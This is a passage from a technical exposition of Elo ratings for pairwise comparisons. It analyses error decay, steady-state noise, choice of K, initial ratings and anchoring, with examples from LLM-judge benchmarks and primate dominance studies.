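The linear approximation gives an expected score of 0.644 for a lead of 100 points, where the exact value is 0.640. At 200 points it gives 0.788, where the exact value is 0.760, so the approximation is usable up to a lead of about 200 points.

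Suppose that an item's rating is $e$ points too high and that the errors of its opponents roughly cancel out. Its forecasts are then too high by about $e/695$ on average, and each comparison lowers its rating by an average of $Ke/695$ points. Every comparison removes the same fraction of whatever error is left, so after $m$ comparisons the remaining share is

$$\left(1 - \frac{K}{695}\right)^m \approx e^{-mK/695}$$

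With K = 32, an item that starts 100 points too low recovers 4.6 points on average in its first comparison. It is still about 37 points too low after 22 comparisons and 10 points too low after 50. In general, 37% of an error is left after 695/K comparisons, a number called the *time constant*, and 10% is left after 1600/K comparisons.

Large errors fade more slowly than the formula predicts. An item rated 400 points too low has a forecast score of 0.09 against opponents of equal strength, so at K = 32 it gains 13 points per comparison on average, compared with 18 under the linear approximation. Mismatched opponents also slow the process. The average correction for a small error is proportional to $E(1-E)$, which is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.083 at a gap of 400 points, so a comparison across that gap corrects the error a third as fast. The formula also assumes that opponents are drawn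 at random from the whole set. If two groups of items rarely meet, an error in the gap between the groups can last much longer.

### How much noise remains

When two equal items have correct ratings, the forecast is 0.5 but the result of a decisive comparison is 1 or 0, so both ratings move by K/2 in a random direction, or 16 points at K = 32. The pull described above counteracts these random moves, and the ratings settle where the two balance.

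Let $v$ be the variance of one rating around its true value. A comparison shrinks the old error by the factor $1 - K/695$, which lowers the variance by a fraction of about $2K/695$, and the new jolt adds $(K/2)^2$. The variance stops changing when

$$\frac{2K}{695}\,v = \frac{K^2}{4}, \qquad v = \frac{695K}{8} \approx 86.9K$$

The *steady-state noise*, the standard deviation of a single rating, is therefore about $\sqrt{86.9K}$ points. The gap between two items includes the noise of both, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt2$ times as large. The last column of the table gives the number of comparisons per item that a batch fit would need to reach the same precision.

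| K | Time constant (comparisons per item) | Comparisons until 10% of an error is left | Noise of one rating (points) | Noise of a gap between two items (points) | Equivalent batch fit (comparisons per item) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 695 | 1,600 | 9 | 13 | 1,390 |
| 4 | 174 | 400 | 19 | 26 | 347 |
| 16 | 43 | 100 | 37 | 53 | 87 |
| 32 | 22 | 50 | 53 | 75 | 43 |
| 64 | 11 | 25 | 75 | 105 | 22 |

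Doubling K halves the time constant but multiplies the noise by only about 1.4. Halving the noise requires dividing K by four, which makes the initial error take four times as long to fade.

At K = 32, two equal items are typically about 75 points apart whenever a researcher stops, which implies a 61% win rate for the higher-rated one. Two items whose true ratings differ by 50 points come out in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. At K = 4 that happens about 3% of the time, if the study runs long enough for the initial error to fade. The distortion is greatest at the top and bottom of a list. Among 50 equal items at K = 32, chance alone puts the top item about 119 points above the average and the bottom item about 119 below it. The ratings then predict that the top item beats the bottom one 80% of the time, although the two are equal.

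Once a rating has settled, more comparisons do not make it less noisy, because each new comparison multiplies the effect of every earlier result by $1 - K/695$. The rating is in effect a weighted average that favours recent results. At K = 32, this average contains about as much information as 43 equally weighted comparisons, so a rating is as noisy after 5,000 comparisons as after 200.

*SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive writing by language models, has a website where visitors compare two anonymous texts and pick the sloppier one or mark both. It rates 18 models with one pass of Elo at K = 32, using 142 to 181 games per model. After 142 games, less than 1% of any initial error is left, so games beyond the first 60 or so added little precision. The formula gives a noise of 53 points, while a batch fit to 162 games per model, the average here, would have an error of about 27 points.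 The raw votes are unpublished, so the ratings cannot be rebuilt.

Ties reduce the noise, because a tie between equal items leaves their ratings unchanged. If a share $t$ of comparisons between equal items ends in ties, the variance falls by that share. On the SlopBench website, visitors marked both texts in 378 of 1,587 accepted votes, or 24%. That share of ties would lower the noise from 53 to about 46 points.

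The formula $\sqrt{86.9K}$ assumes that results are as random as the Bradley–Terry probabilities imply. It will usually overstate how much the ratings fluctuate if the judge always gives the same verdict on a pair, because such a judge adds no randomness. The ratings still shift with the order in which the pairs come up, and the gaps between them keep growing with the number of comparisons, as the previous section showed.

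### Why the pairing scheme does not change the noise

The derivation above took one item at a time and random opponents, but the noise formula holds more generally. For any gradient method with a small constant step, the stationary covariance $\Sigma$ of the estimates, divided by the step size, solves

$$H\Sigma + \Sigma H = \text{covariance of the gradient noise}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. *Sharp Stationary Gaussian Approximation for Constant-Stepsize SGD* (2026) uses this equation to describe the long-run distribution of such methods. In the Bradley–Terry model, a pair of items adds $p(1-p)$ times the frequency of its comparisons to $H$, and it adds exactly the same amount to the noise. The two matrices are therefore equal and the solution is $\Sigma = \tfrac12 I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix (leaving aside the average of all the ratings,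 which never moves). The variance of a rating is $\eta/2$ on the natural scale, and converting to points gives 86.9K again.

A pair that is rarely compared receives fewer random changes and fewer corrections, in the same proportion, so its noise settles at the same level but takes longer to get there. For the same reason, the noise formula is roughly right for unequal items, but the fading formula is not. The argument requires a scheme that connects all the items and chooses pairs without using the current ratings, and it is an approximation for small steps. Including the next term multiplies the variance by $1/(1 - K/695)$, which raises the noise from 53 to 54 points at K = 32 and from 75 to 78 at K = 64.

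### Proofs about long-run ratings

Mathematicians have only recently proved results of this kind for Elo without assuming that the items are nearly equal. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, assume that the Bradley–Terry model is true and that each pair comes up with a fixed probability. They cap all ratings at a distance $M$ from the average, on the natural scale. If $\rho_k$ is the true rating of item $k$ and $X_k$ its Elo rating in the long run, they prove that

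$$\frac1n\sum_k \left(\mathbb{E}[X_k] - \rho_k\right)^2 \le \frac{4e^{4M}\eta}{\lambda_q n}, \qquad \frac1n\sum_k \mathrm{Var}(X_k) \le \frac{3e^{2M}\eta}{\lambda_q n}$$

The left-hand inequality limits the *bias*, the distance between an item's average rating and its true rating, and the other limits the noise. Both limits are proportional to $\eta$, and so to K. The *spectral gap* $\lambda_q$ measures how quickly information spreads through the network of pairs. It is zero if some items are never compared with the rest, and $\lambda_q n$ is about 2 when pairs are chosen at random.

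These bounds are far from tight. For random pairs, K = 32, and true ratings within 174 points of the average ($M = 1$), the variance bound allows noise of about 248 points, while the approximation gives 53. The bounds show that as K decreases, the error shrinks at least as fast as the square root of K, even when items differ in strength, but they don't help in choosing a particular K.

Cortez and Tossounian (2026), in *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*, remove the cap on the ratings and assume that every pair is equally likely. They prove that the ratings approach one long-run distribution exponentially fast from any starting point, and that the average error in that distribution is at most $C\sqrt K$ for small K, where $C$ depends on how far apart the true strengths are. The long-run ratings therefore converge to the true ones as K shrinks to zero. The bound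 is again loose. For equal items at K = 32 it is about 238 points, while noise of 53 points means an average error of 42.

Their simulations test the square-root rule. They score a win as 1 and a loss as −1, so their K is half the chess K. The values here are converted to chess K. With two items and K ranging from about 0.35 to 350, the error followed $\sqrt K$ closely at the low end, then grew faster, roughly in proportion to K. When the two items were equal, raising K widened the distribution of ratings and also split it into two humps, so the noise is reliably bell-shaped around the true value only when K is small. The theorems require K below 695, which is far above what any study is likely to use.

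### Biased ratings, unbiased forecasts

Both papers find that Elo ratings are slightly wrong even on average, but that the forecasts they produce are right on average. In the long run an item's average rating stops changing, so its average gain per comparison must be zero. Since the gain is $K(S - E)$, its average forecast must equal its average score. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti state this for each item across all its opponents, weighted by how often it meets them, and for ratings without a cap. *Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent for Probabilistic Modeling* (2018) gives the general version, that the average gradient is zero once a constant-step method has settled.

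The ratings are biased because the logistic curve flattens as the lead grows above zero. A lead that is 50 points too large therefore raises the forecast by less than a lead 50 points too small lowers it, so the average lead has to be too large for the forecasts to be right on average. For two items that only meet each other, the excess is about $\tfrac{K}{2}(2p-1)$ points by a second-order expansion, where $p$ is the stronger item's true win rate. At K = 32 and $p$ = 0.75, the average lead is about 199 points instead of 191. That excess is small next to a noise of 75 points. Cortez and Tossounian saw the same exaggeration in simulations with a very large K.

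Even when ratings are right on average, part of a large lead is usually luck. If true ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points, the variance of true gaps is 20,000, and at K = 32 the noise adds about 5,560. The best guess for the true gap behind a displayed gap of 100 points is then 100 × 20,000/25,560, or about 78 points. For this reason, Szczecinski recommends one scale for updating the ratings and a wider one for turning them into predictions, with the correction depending on how spread out the true strengths are. This improved predictive accuracy substantially. Applied to six years of FIFA's ranking of men's football teams, the method also showed that the ratings of the vast majority of teams had not yet converged. National teams play few matches, so the problem there is that old errors fade slowly, rather than noise.

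### Averaging the ratings over time

Since the ratings fluctuate around a nearly correct value, their average over many comparisons is much more accurate than the latest ratings. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti's main theorem shows that, if the average excludes an initial period, its squared error is very likely to be at most a fixed multiple of $\eta + (\ln n)^2/(\lambda_q t)$, where $t$ is the number of comparisons in the average. The multiple depends on the spread of the true ratings and on how the pairs are drawn. The first term allows for the bias, and the second vanishes as comparisons accumulate. If $\eta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, the error rate matches, up to a logarithmic factor, one of the known guarantees for fitting all comparisons at once.

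Under the approximation for similar items, an item's rating averaged over $M_a$ of its comparisons has a variance of about $120{,}700/M_a$, whatever K is, because a larger K adds more noise but also makes it fade sooner. A batch fit to $M_a$ comparisons per item has the same variance. At K = 32, a study with 300 comparisons per item could ignore the first 100 and average each rating over the other 200. The error would be about 25 points, instead of 53 for the final ratings. This needs no new judgements, only a record of the ratings along the way. The small bias remains, and *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that for such methods it is proportional to the step size.

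### Choosing K for a known number of comparisons

In many studies the researcher knows the budget in advance. If all items start at the same rating and the true ratings have a standard deviation of $s$ around it, the expected squared error after $m$ comparisons per item is approximately

$$s^2 e^{-2mK/695} + 86.9K\left(1 - e^{-2mK/695}\right)$$

The left term is the initial error that remains, and the right term is the accumulated noise. Choosing K to minimise their sum for $s$ = 100 gives the second column of this table. In the last column, K shrinks during the study, with $K = 695/(k + 12)$ for an item's $k$-th comparison.

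| Comparisons per item | Best constant K | Error with best constant K | Error with K = 32 | Error with shrinking K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31 | 63 | 63 | 61 |
| 50 | 19 | 47 | 53 | 44 |
| 100 | 12 | 36 | 53 | 33 |
| 200 | 7 | 28 | 53 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 14 | 53 | 11 |

The customary K of 32 is about right for 20 comparisons per item but increasingly excessive beyond 50. Items that are further apart need a larger K because there is more initial error to remove. With a spread of 200 points and 100 comparisons per item, the best constant K is about 17 instead of 12. The error changes little near the best K, so a rough guess at the spread is enough. With only 20 comparisons per item, even the best K leaves an error of more than half the spread of the items.

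### Letting K shrink

A constant K has to compromise between the start of a study, when ratings need large moves, and the end, when large moves only add noise. A decreasing K avoids this compromise. The schedule $695/k$ would give every comparison equal weight, just as a running average does by dividing each new deviation by the number of observations so far. The 12 added to $k$ in the table keeps the early steps from being too large. It equals $120{,}700/s^2$, the number of comparisons that give as much information as knowing the spread in advance.

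Convergence depends on how fast the steps shrink. The textbook conditions require the steps to add up to infinity, so that the ratings can move any distance, and their squares to add up to a finite number, so that the noise dies out. Steps proportional to $1/k$ satisfy both conditions. Steps that shrink by a fixed percentage each time satisfy only the second, so the ratings may stop moving before they reach the right values.

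Wang and colleagues use a schedule of this kind in LigBench. A language model compares a new idea with published papers whose scores are fixed, so only the new idea's score moves. Scores run from 0 to 5, and $d = 1.5$ replaces 400. At comparison $t$, counted from zero, K is $0.5 \times 0.95^t$, which starts at about 133 in chess units. Over an unlimited number of comparisons, K sums to 10 points, so the formula for fading implies that about 2% of an initial error can never disappear. Wang and colleagues tried several settings, and calculating this permanent share for each one helps to explain their results.

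| Starting K | Factor per comparison | Initial error that never fades | Comparisons before stopping | Mean error of final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 32% | 28.4 | 0.287 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 10% | 35.2 | 0.264 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 15% | 18.7 | 0.271 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 2% | 22.3 | 0.251 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | under 1% | 31.6 | 0.249 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 7% | 14.2 | 0.298 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | under 1% | 17.8 | 0.273 |

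A K that starts at 0.3 and decays quickly leaves much of the initial error in place. A K that starts at 0.7 stops soonest but ends with more error than one that starts at 0.5, at both decay rates tested for the two, presumably because of noise. Wang and colleagues chose a starting K of 0.5 and a decay of 0.95 as a compromise, although a slower decay was marginally more accurate.

The proof that LigBench's score converges to the idea's true value does not hold, partly because the steps have a finite sum. Another reason is that after every update, LigBench passes the score through a function that keeps it between 0 and 5 by pulling it towards 2.5. A score of 4 becomes 3.84 even if the judge's verdict matched the forecast exactly. The pull does not weaken as K shrinks, so with unlimited comparisons every idea would end at 2.5. Applied 22 times with no other change to the score, the function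 takes a 4 to about 3.1. LigBench keeps scores from all reaching 2.5 by stopping when one update changes the score by less than a set threshold. However, a single tie with a paper of equal score hardly moves the rating and can stop the process at once.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSG*, tie K to the number of matches an item has already played. Their system has a language model write 11 versions of an optimisation program, and a judge compares the versions in pairs without running them. An item that has played $m_i$ matches uses

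$$K_i = 32\left(1 + \frac{50}{m_i + 10}\right)$$

AutoSG's K starts at 192 and falls towards 32, but each program plays only about six matches, and K is still 139 at the sixth. K would need 490 matches to come within 10% of 32, so the 32 in the formula has almost no effect in practice.

For six matches, a large K is defensible. By the approximation for similar items, it leaves about a fifth of the initial error, whereas a constant K of 32 would leave three-quarters. It also adds noise of about 120 points per program. If all 11 programs were equally good and the judge's verdicts were coin tosses, the winner would finish roughly 190 points above the average. Gu and colleagues report that the tournament reliably picked out a top-performing program in nine runs, which suggests that their judge was much more consistent than a coin toss.

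*DiscoGen* (2026), which ranks language models by their results on machine-learning tasks, goes through the same recorded comparisons 1,000 times, each time in a new random order, while K falls from 32 to 1. The repeated passes add no information, but they let K become small without leaving any initial error behind. The noise due to K drops to 9 points or less, and the ratings end up close to those of a batch fit. The uncertainty from the limited set of comparisons remains, and *DiscoGen* estimates it by resampling the data 100 times.

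A researcher can also use the behavior of the ratings to decide when to reduce K. *On Convergence-Diagnostic based Step Sizes for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) studies methods that keep the step size constant until progress stalls, cut it by a fixed factor, and repeat. This suits a study without a fixed budget, because a large K quickly brings the ratings close to the right values and each cut then reduces their fluctuation. In noisy data, however, a stall is hard to distinguish from slow progress.

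### Why chess keeps K constant

Chess players are moving targets, and a K that shrank to zero would leave their ratings stuck in the past. Suppose that a player's strength changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of $w$ points between games. The lag behind these changes adds $695w^2/(2K)$ to the variance of the rating error, so the total is

$$86.9K + \frac{695\,w^2}{2K}$$

which is smallest at $K = 2w$. On this rough model, a K of 32 is best for players whose strength shifts by about 16 points from one game to the next, and a K of 10 for players who shift by about 5. That fits the practice of chess organisations, which give steadier players a smaller K. Cortez and Tossounian put the usual chess range at 10 to 40, which corresponds to time constants of about 70 games and 17 games, and to a noise of 29 and 59 points.

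Elo justified a K of 32 by nearly the same calculation, on the grounds that the old rating should count for about 25 games. His straight-line version of the rule has a slope of 1/800, and 800/32 is 25. The true slope for evenly matched players is 1/695, which gives about 22 games.

No one has proved how well Elo tracks players whose strength changes. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti list it among their open questions, and so do Cortez and Tossounian. For an essay or a job skill, $w$ is zero, so the formula has no best constant K above zero, and K should be smaller in a longer study. The exception is when a judge's standards drift during the study. With a constant K, the ratings would then follow the latest standards, and the earlier ones would gradually lose their influence. If the study needs one consistent list, keeping the judge fixed is better than choosing a K to follow the drift.

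## When does the initial rating matter?

Some studies start every item at 1000 and others at 1500, but the choice makes no difference because it only shifts all the ratings by the same amount. The initial rating does matter when items have had few comparisons, when some join late, when they start at different values, or when a researcher compares ratings from separate pools whose items were never compared with each other.

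### Why a common start only shifts the scale

When every item starts at the same rating, the value of that rating doesn't affect the final order, gaps or forecasts. Suppose a researcher replays the same comparisons twice, starting every item at $r$ the first time and at $r + c$ the second. Forecasts depend only on differences between ratings, so both runs make the same forecast for the first comparison and, after the same result, add and subtract the same number of points. Each rating in the second run is therefore still $c$ points above its counterpart in the first, and the same argument applies to every later comparison.

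The initial rating matters if any step of the procedure uses the absolute level of a rating. For example, some chess federations lower K once a player passes a certain rating. LigBench, the system from the previous section that scores research ideas from 0 to 5, pulls every score towards 2.5, so its starting score matters. Percentage comparisons between ratings are meaningless because they depend on the arbitrary starting point of the scale, so an essay at 1200 is not "20% better" than one at 1000.

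*Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varies the starting value and the other Elo settings on the same set of comparisons. It uses PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI assistant were. Each item is a request paired with the profile of one rater, and five language models vote on which of two items would receive the higher harm rating. Each of the 9,789 items has about 40 comparisons. The table gives the share of item pairs that the Elo ratings put in the same order as the human ratings.

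| Setting | Agreement with human order |
|---|---|
| Default: start 1500, K = 32, scale 400 | 78.819% |
| Start 0 | 78.819% |
| Start 3000 | 78.819% |
| Default, average of ten random replay orders | 78.756% |
| Default, reversed replay order | 78.708% |
| Default, comparisons of different people on one request first | 78.593% |
| Default, comparisons of one person's requests first | 78.569% |
| K = 8 | 78.020% |
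| K = 16, or scale 800 | 78.391% |
| K = 64, or scale 200 | 78.964% |
| K = 128 | 78.925% |

The figures for other values of K and the scale are also averages over ten random replay orders. Doubling K gives the same ranking as halving the 400 in the formula, because the ranking depends only on their ratio. Varying the replay order changed the agreement by at most a quarter of a percentage point.

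The measure depends only on the order of the ratings, so it does not detect when the gaps between them are too small. With K = 8 and 40 comparisons per item, about 63% of an initial error remains, by the previous section's approximation. Since all items started at the same rating, the remaining error pulls the ratings towards that value but barely changes their order.

### Few comparisons

In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), language models judged 229 moral acts in pairs. Every act started at 1000 and took part in about 15 comparisons. At K = 32, half of the initial error remains after that many comparisons. An act that belongs at 1200 would be rated about 1100 on average, and the study would understate how strongly the judge distinguishes between acts.

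The ranking also becomes less accurate if some items have far fewer comparisons than others. Suppose one essay belongs at 1200 and has had 5 comparisons, while another belongs at 1100 and has had 50. At K = 32 their average ratings are about 1042 and 1091, so the weaker essay is rated nearly 50 points higher.

A batch fit can also include a prior on the ratings, but the researcher can choose its weight. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which rates objects that AI models design, uses a Bradley–Terry fit whose prior has a mean of 1000 and a standard deviation of 800 points. That prior carries about as much information as a fifth of one comparison. In Elo, the weight of the starting value depends on K and the number of comparisons. At K = 32, that weight is still about a half after 15 comparisons.

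### A newcomer that starts too low

Suppose every essay in a large pool has settled at its correct rating of 1000. A researcher adds an essay that deserves 1300, starts it at 1000, and keeps K at 32. The new essay should beat each of the others 84.9% of the time, but the forecast is 50%, so it gains 32 × (0.849 − 0.5) = 11.2 points on average in its first comparison. Repeating the calculation with each new rating shows how the essay's rating changes on average.

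| Comparisons played by the newcomer | Average rating | Points still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1000 | 300 |
| 1 | 1011 | 289 |
| 10 | 1091 | 209 |
| 20 | 1150 | 150 |
| 50 | 1237 | 63 |
| 100 | 1283 | 17 |

Here, an error of 63 points remains after 50 comparisons, because errors shrink more slowly when items are unevenly matched. If the items were evenly matched, about 10% of the initial error, or 30 points, would remain.

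The points the newcomer gains come from its opponents. The first opponent loses 85% of the time and drops 16 points when it does, whereas it would drop only 4.8 if the forecast were correct. If it wins, it gains 16 points instead of 27.2. On average it drops 11.2 points, when a correctly rated essay should neither gain nor lose. By the newcomer's twentieth comparison, its opponents have lost a total of 150 points. They are now underrated, so they tend to take points from the essays they are compared with next, and the loss gradually spreads through the pool.

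The loss does no harm once it is spread evenly. In a pool of 30 old essays, the newcomer would end at about 1290 and the others at 990, which keeps the correct gap of 300. Before that, essays that have met the newcomer rank below equally good ones that have not. With one newcomer and random opponents this effect is small, since a loss of 11 points is well within the usual noise of 53 at K = 32. The effect is larger if many items arrive at once, or if the newcomer meets the same few opponents repeatedly. If its first 20 comparisons were against only five essays, and those essays met no others meanwhile, each would lose nearly 30 points.

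A separate K for each item reduces the problem. In *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System* (2025), K falls in steps as a player plays more games, so ratings change quickly at first and slowly later. With a K of 128 for the new essay and 8 for its opponent, the first comparison would raise the new essay's rating by 45 points on average and lower its opponent's by 3, so the total number of points would no longer stay constant.

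Systems that keep producing new items routinely add them after earlier items have been rated. Co-Scientist, an AI system that proposes and ranks research hypotheses, gives each new hypothesis a rating of 1200, according to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025). It also gives newer and top-ranking hypotheses priority in matches, which shortens the time a good newcomer is underrated. But if later hypotheses are generally better than early ones, newcomers will keep starting too low at 1200.

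The programming contest site TopCoder has a similar problem, because its new players have become stronger over the years. *An Elo-based rating system for TopCoder SRM* (2019) proposes raising the initial rating from 1200 by a fixed amount each year. Removing items can also make a fixed initial rating wrong. *The self-justifying Elo rating system* (2018) points out that the average rating shifts when the players who leave are above or below it. If a researcher drops the 10 worst of 50 ideas, and those 10 average 900 in a pool that averaged 1000, the remaining 40 average 1025. A new idea that starts at 1000 is then 25 points below the average before its first comparison.

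### Starting from prior ranks: the chimpanzees of Budongo

Initial ratings also matter in biology, where researchers use Elo ratings to infer dominance hierarchies from fights, threats and gestures of submission. Animals may interact rarely, and young or immigrant animals keep joining the group. Researchers often discard the *burn-in*, the early period in which ratings still mostly reflect the common start. *Dominance rank but not body size influences female reproductive success*, a study of mountain gorillas, used a female's rank only after ten interactions. Its K of 100 leaves about a fifth of an error in the initial rating after ten interactions. At K = 32, reducing the error that much would take about 33 comparisons.

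Newton-Fisher (2017), in *Modeling Social Dominance*, shows how long burn-in can last. The data were 405 aggressive interactions among 14 male chimpanzees in Uganda's Budongo Forest over about ten months. Newton-Fisher checked the ratings against pant-grunts, calls with which a chimpanzee acknowledges another as dominant. When all the males started with the same rating, the ratings contradicted the direction of pant-grunts 14 times and at times put young adolescents above older males. The ratings became somewhat stable only after five months.

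Newton-Fisher then gave each male a starting rating based on his rank in earlier records:

$$E_i = S_e + (x - r_i)\,K\,r_i^{-I}$$

Here $S_e$ is the central value (1000), $r_i$ is the male's earlier rank (1 for the top male), $x$ is the median rank, and K is 200. If $I = 0$, neighbours in rank start 200 points apart, so the 14 males' starting ratings run from 2300 down to −300. If $I = 0.3$, the top male still starts at 2300 but the lowest starts at about 411, which stretches the top of the hierarchy and compresses the bottom.

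The contradictions fell from 14 to 2 with even spacing and to 3 with stretched spacing. They fell to 1 when K also varied with the severity of the aggression. Rough categories (alpha, high, medium and low) worked as well as exact ranks, but identifying only the top male did little for the other males. The correlation between rank and mating success also strengthened from −0.51 to −0.93, although both the starting ratings and K differed in that comparison.

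With equal initial ratings, the top male's rating kept rising throughout the study, although he had held his position for almost nine years. Newton-Fisher attributed this and other symptoms to burn-in, but the rise may have another cause. The rating of an item that almost always wins keeps rising whatever its initial value, and a higher initial rating only slows the rise.

For fixed items such as essays, starting ratings based on prior knowledge help most when each item has few comparisons. Suppose that prior knowledge halves the typical error of the starting ratings from 200 points to 100. With the best constant K in each case, the previous section's approximation gives a final error of about 63 points instead of 79 after 20 comparisons per item, and 36 instead of 42 after 100. However, if the starting ratings come from scores that the same judge gave each essay directly, the final ratings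 will partly repeat those scores, so agreement between the two proves little.

### Fitting the starting ratings to the data

A researcher can estimate K and every starting rating from the data by choosing the values that make the observed results most probable. Foerster, Franz and colleagues (2016), in *Chimpanzee females queue but males compete for social status*, did this for chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania, using 2,741 interactions among 22 males and 1,015 among 44 females. They compared three rules for how an animal enters the hierarchy, fitting K for each.

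The table gives the results. AIC rewards a good fit and penalises each extra fitted number. The gap is a model's AIC minus the lowest AIC for that sex, so the best model has a gap of 0.

| Entry rule | Males: K | Males: AIC gap | Males: results predicted | Females: K | Females: AIC gap | Females: results predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rating for all | 137.0 | 0 | 95.1% | 66.8 | 98.0 | 82.7% |
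| Lowest rating in the group | 130.3 | 29.6 | 95.4% | 49.7 | 37.2 | 86.8% |
| Fitted for each animal | 133.1 | 5.9 | 95.7% | under 0.001 | 0 | 89.8% |

Males challenge each other and change rank, so their ratings need a large K, which also quickly corrects a wrong starting rating. Fitting 22 separate starting ratings for them improved the predictions too little to justify the extra parameters. For females, fitted starting ratings were clearly best, and K fell to practically zero. The frequent rank changes that appeared when all females started with the same rating were mostly corrections of wrong starting values. To check that the near-zero K was not just a result of sparse data, Foerster and colleagues cut the male data down to the female rate of interaction 100 times, and the fitted K was never below 115.

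When K is zero, each item keeps its initial rating whatever the results. The probability of all the results then depends only on the initial ratings, and choosing the ratings that maximise this probability is a batch fit. With the logistic curve, it is exactly the Bradley–Terry fit.

Silk, Roberts and colleagues (2018), in *To grunt or not to grunt*, also fitted a K of about 0 in two groups of female olive baboons in Kenya. The ratings predicted 92% of results in one group and 82% in the other. Among female gorillas, Smit and Robbins (2025), in *Female gorillas form highly stable dominance relationships*, fitted a K of virtually 0 in three groups and 122 in a fourth, the only group in which any pair of females swapped ranks. The fourth group also had the fewest interactions, so a shortage of data does not explain the zeros in the others. Four of the 11 females who entered a hierarchy during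 the study ranked above at least one resident from the start, so a rule that newcomers start at the bottom would have placed them too low.

Essays and job skills do not change, so they should behave like the stable females. If a researcher fits both K and the starting ratings and K comes out well above zero, something has probably drifted, most likely the judge. As in any batch fit without a prior, an item with only wins or only losses gets no finite rating. Foerster and colleagues left such animals out, while Smit and Robbins added invented wins for four females who had only lost.

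The fitted starting ratings also use results from the whole study, so the percentages in the table measure how well the model describes the data. Forecasts of new results would probably be somewhat worse. When all the items exist before the study begins, late entry can be avoided more simply. *Adaptive immune responses to vaccination reflect social status at first exposure*, a study of macaques, counted only interactions after the last female had joined her group.

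### Comparing separate pools

If two pools of items are never compared with each other, the results don't show which pool is better. Adding 200 points to every rating in one pool changes no forecast within either pool, so the results fit the shifted ratings equally well. Starting both pools at 1000 assumes that their averages are equal.

In *CytoCoScientist* (2026), a language model compares biological hypotheses within each round, and the ratings reflect preferences in that round only. A hypothesis rated 1100 in one round may be worse than one rated 1050 in another. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) fixes one reference rating at zero in every pool, but warns that ratings from different pools "cannot simply be subtracted". A fixed reference sets the zero point of each scale, but it links two scales only if both use the same item as the reference.

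Linking them takes *anchors*, items that the same judge compares in both pools. If $a$ anchors appear in pools 1 and 2, the estimated offset between the pools is the average difference in their ratings:

$$\hat c = \frac{1}{a}\sum_{i=1}^{a}\left(R_i^{(1)} - R_i^{(2)}\right)$$

The researcher adds $\hat c$ to every rating in pool 2. At K = 32, noise in the final ratings gives this offset a standard error of about $75/\sqrt{a}$ points with $a$ anchors, so a single anchor can misplace the whole pool by 75 points, while ten reduce the error to about 24. The anchors should cover the range of quality, because comparisons between very unequal items carry little information.

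*Bayes-Entropy Collaborative Driven Agents for Research Hypotheses Generation and Optimization* (2025) uses a single anchor. It compares generated hypotheses with the abstract of a real published paper on the same question and reports the rating difference. Readers can compare these differences between rounds on one question, subject to the noise in the abstract's rating, but not between questions, because each question has a different abstract and some papers are better than others.

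A frozen reference pool solves the problem of late entry, because new items cannot change the old ratings or each other's. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a model compare every pair among 50 paintings, computed their Elo ratings and froze them. The model then compared each further painting with ten random members of the pool. This takes about 31,000 comparisons, instead of the 4.5 million needed to compare every pair in the full collection. The new ratings are less precise, since ten comparisons with evenly matched references leave an error of roughly 110 points if the verdicts are as random as the Bradley–Terry model implies.

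The same researchers also used anchors to put three categories of Chinese painting on one scale. Experts had compared paintings only within a category, but they had also scored each one from 1 to 5. The paintings whose scores the experts agreed on became anchors. After each pass through the comparisons, the procedure moved each anchor's rating part of the way towards a target based on its score:

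$$q_i \leftarrow q_i + \alpha(\bar q_i - q_i)$$

Here $q_i$ is the anchor's current rating, $\bar q_i$ is its target and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pull. The average difference between the Elo and Bradley–Terry scores was 0.282 on the five-point scale without anchors and 0.157 with them. Some of that agreement comes from both methods using the same targets. The common scale also depends on what the experts meant by a 4, so it is only as good as their scores.

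## How many comparisons does a stable ranking need?

Ten comparisons per item leave an error of about 110 points in a typical rating, even with an unbiased judge and the best method of calculation. Whether ten are enough depends on how far apart the items' ratings are and on what the researcher means by a stable ranking.

### Settled, repeatable and correct

"Stable" can mean three things. Ratings are *settled* if further comparisons barely move them. A ranking is *repeatable* if new judgements of the same items give nearly the same order. It is *correct* if the order matches the quality the researcher wants to measure.

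Whether ratings look settled depends mostly on K. Suppose a researcher compares each of 50 essays ten times with K = 1. No rating can move more than 10 points, so a plot of the ratings over time is almost flat. Every forecast stays close to 0.5, so the final order is practically the order of win counts. Ten results per essay are weak evidence. If the true ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points, the final order has a correlation of about 0.63 with the true one, and the order from a second set of ten comparisons per essay would have a correlation of only about 0.4 with the first. With K = 64, the ratings would jump by about 30 points at a time, yet the order after ten comparisons would be about as repeatable.

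A repeatable ranking can still be wrong. If the judge always picks the longer essay, more comparisons make the ranking more stable, but the essays are still ordered by length rather than quality.

### The best precision a budget allows

*Fisher information* measures how much we can learn about an item's strength from one comparison. In the Bradley–Terry model, it equals the variance of the forecast error $S_A - E_A$, which is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the item's true win probability. It is largest, at 1/4, when the two items are evenly matched.

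If an item has $m$ comparisons with equally strong opponents whose ratings are well known, its total information is $m/4$. No unbiased method can then estimate its strength with a variance below $4/m$ on the natural-logarithm scale. The standard error in rating points is therefore

$$\text{SE} = \frac{400}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{2}{\sqrt m} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt m}$$

As with steady-state noise, the error of a difference is $\sqrt2$ times that of one rating. The fourth column gives the observed difference needed to rule out equality at the 95% level.

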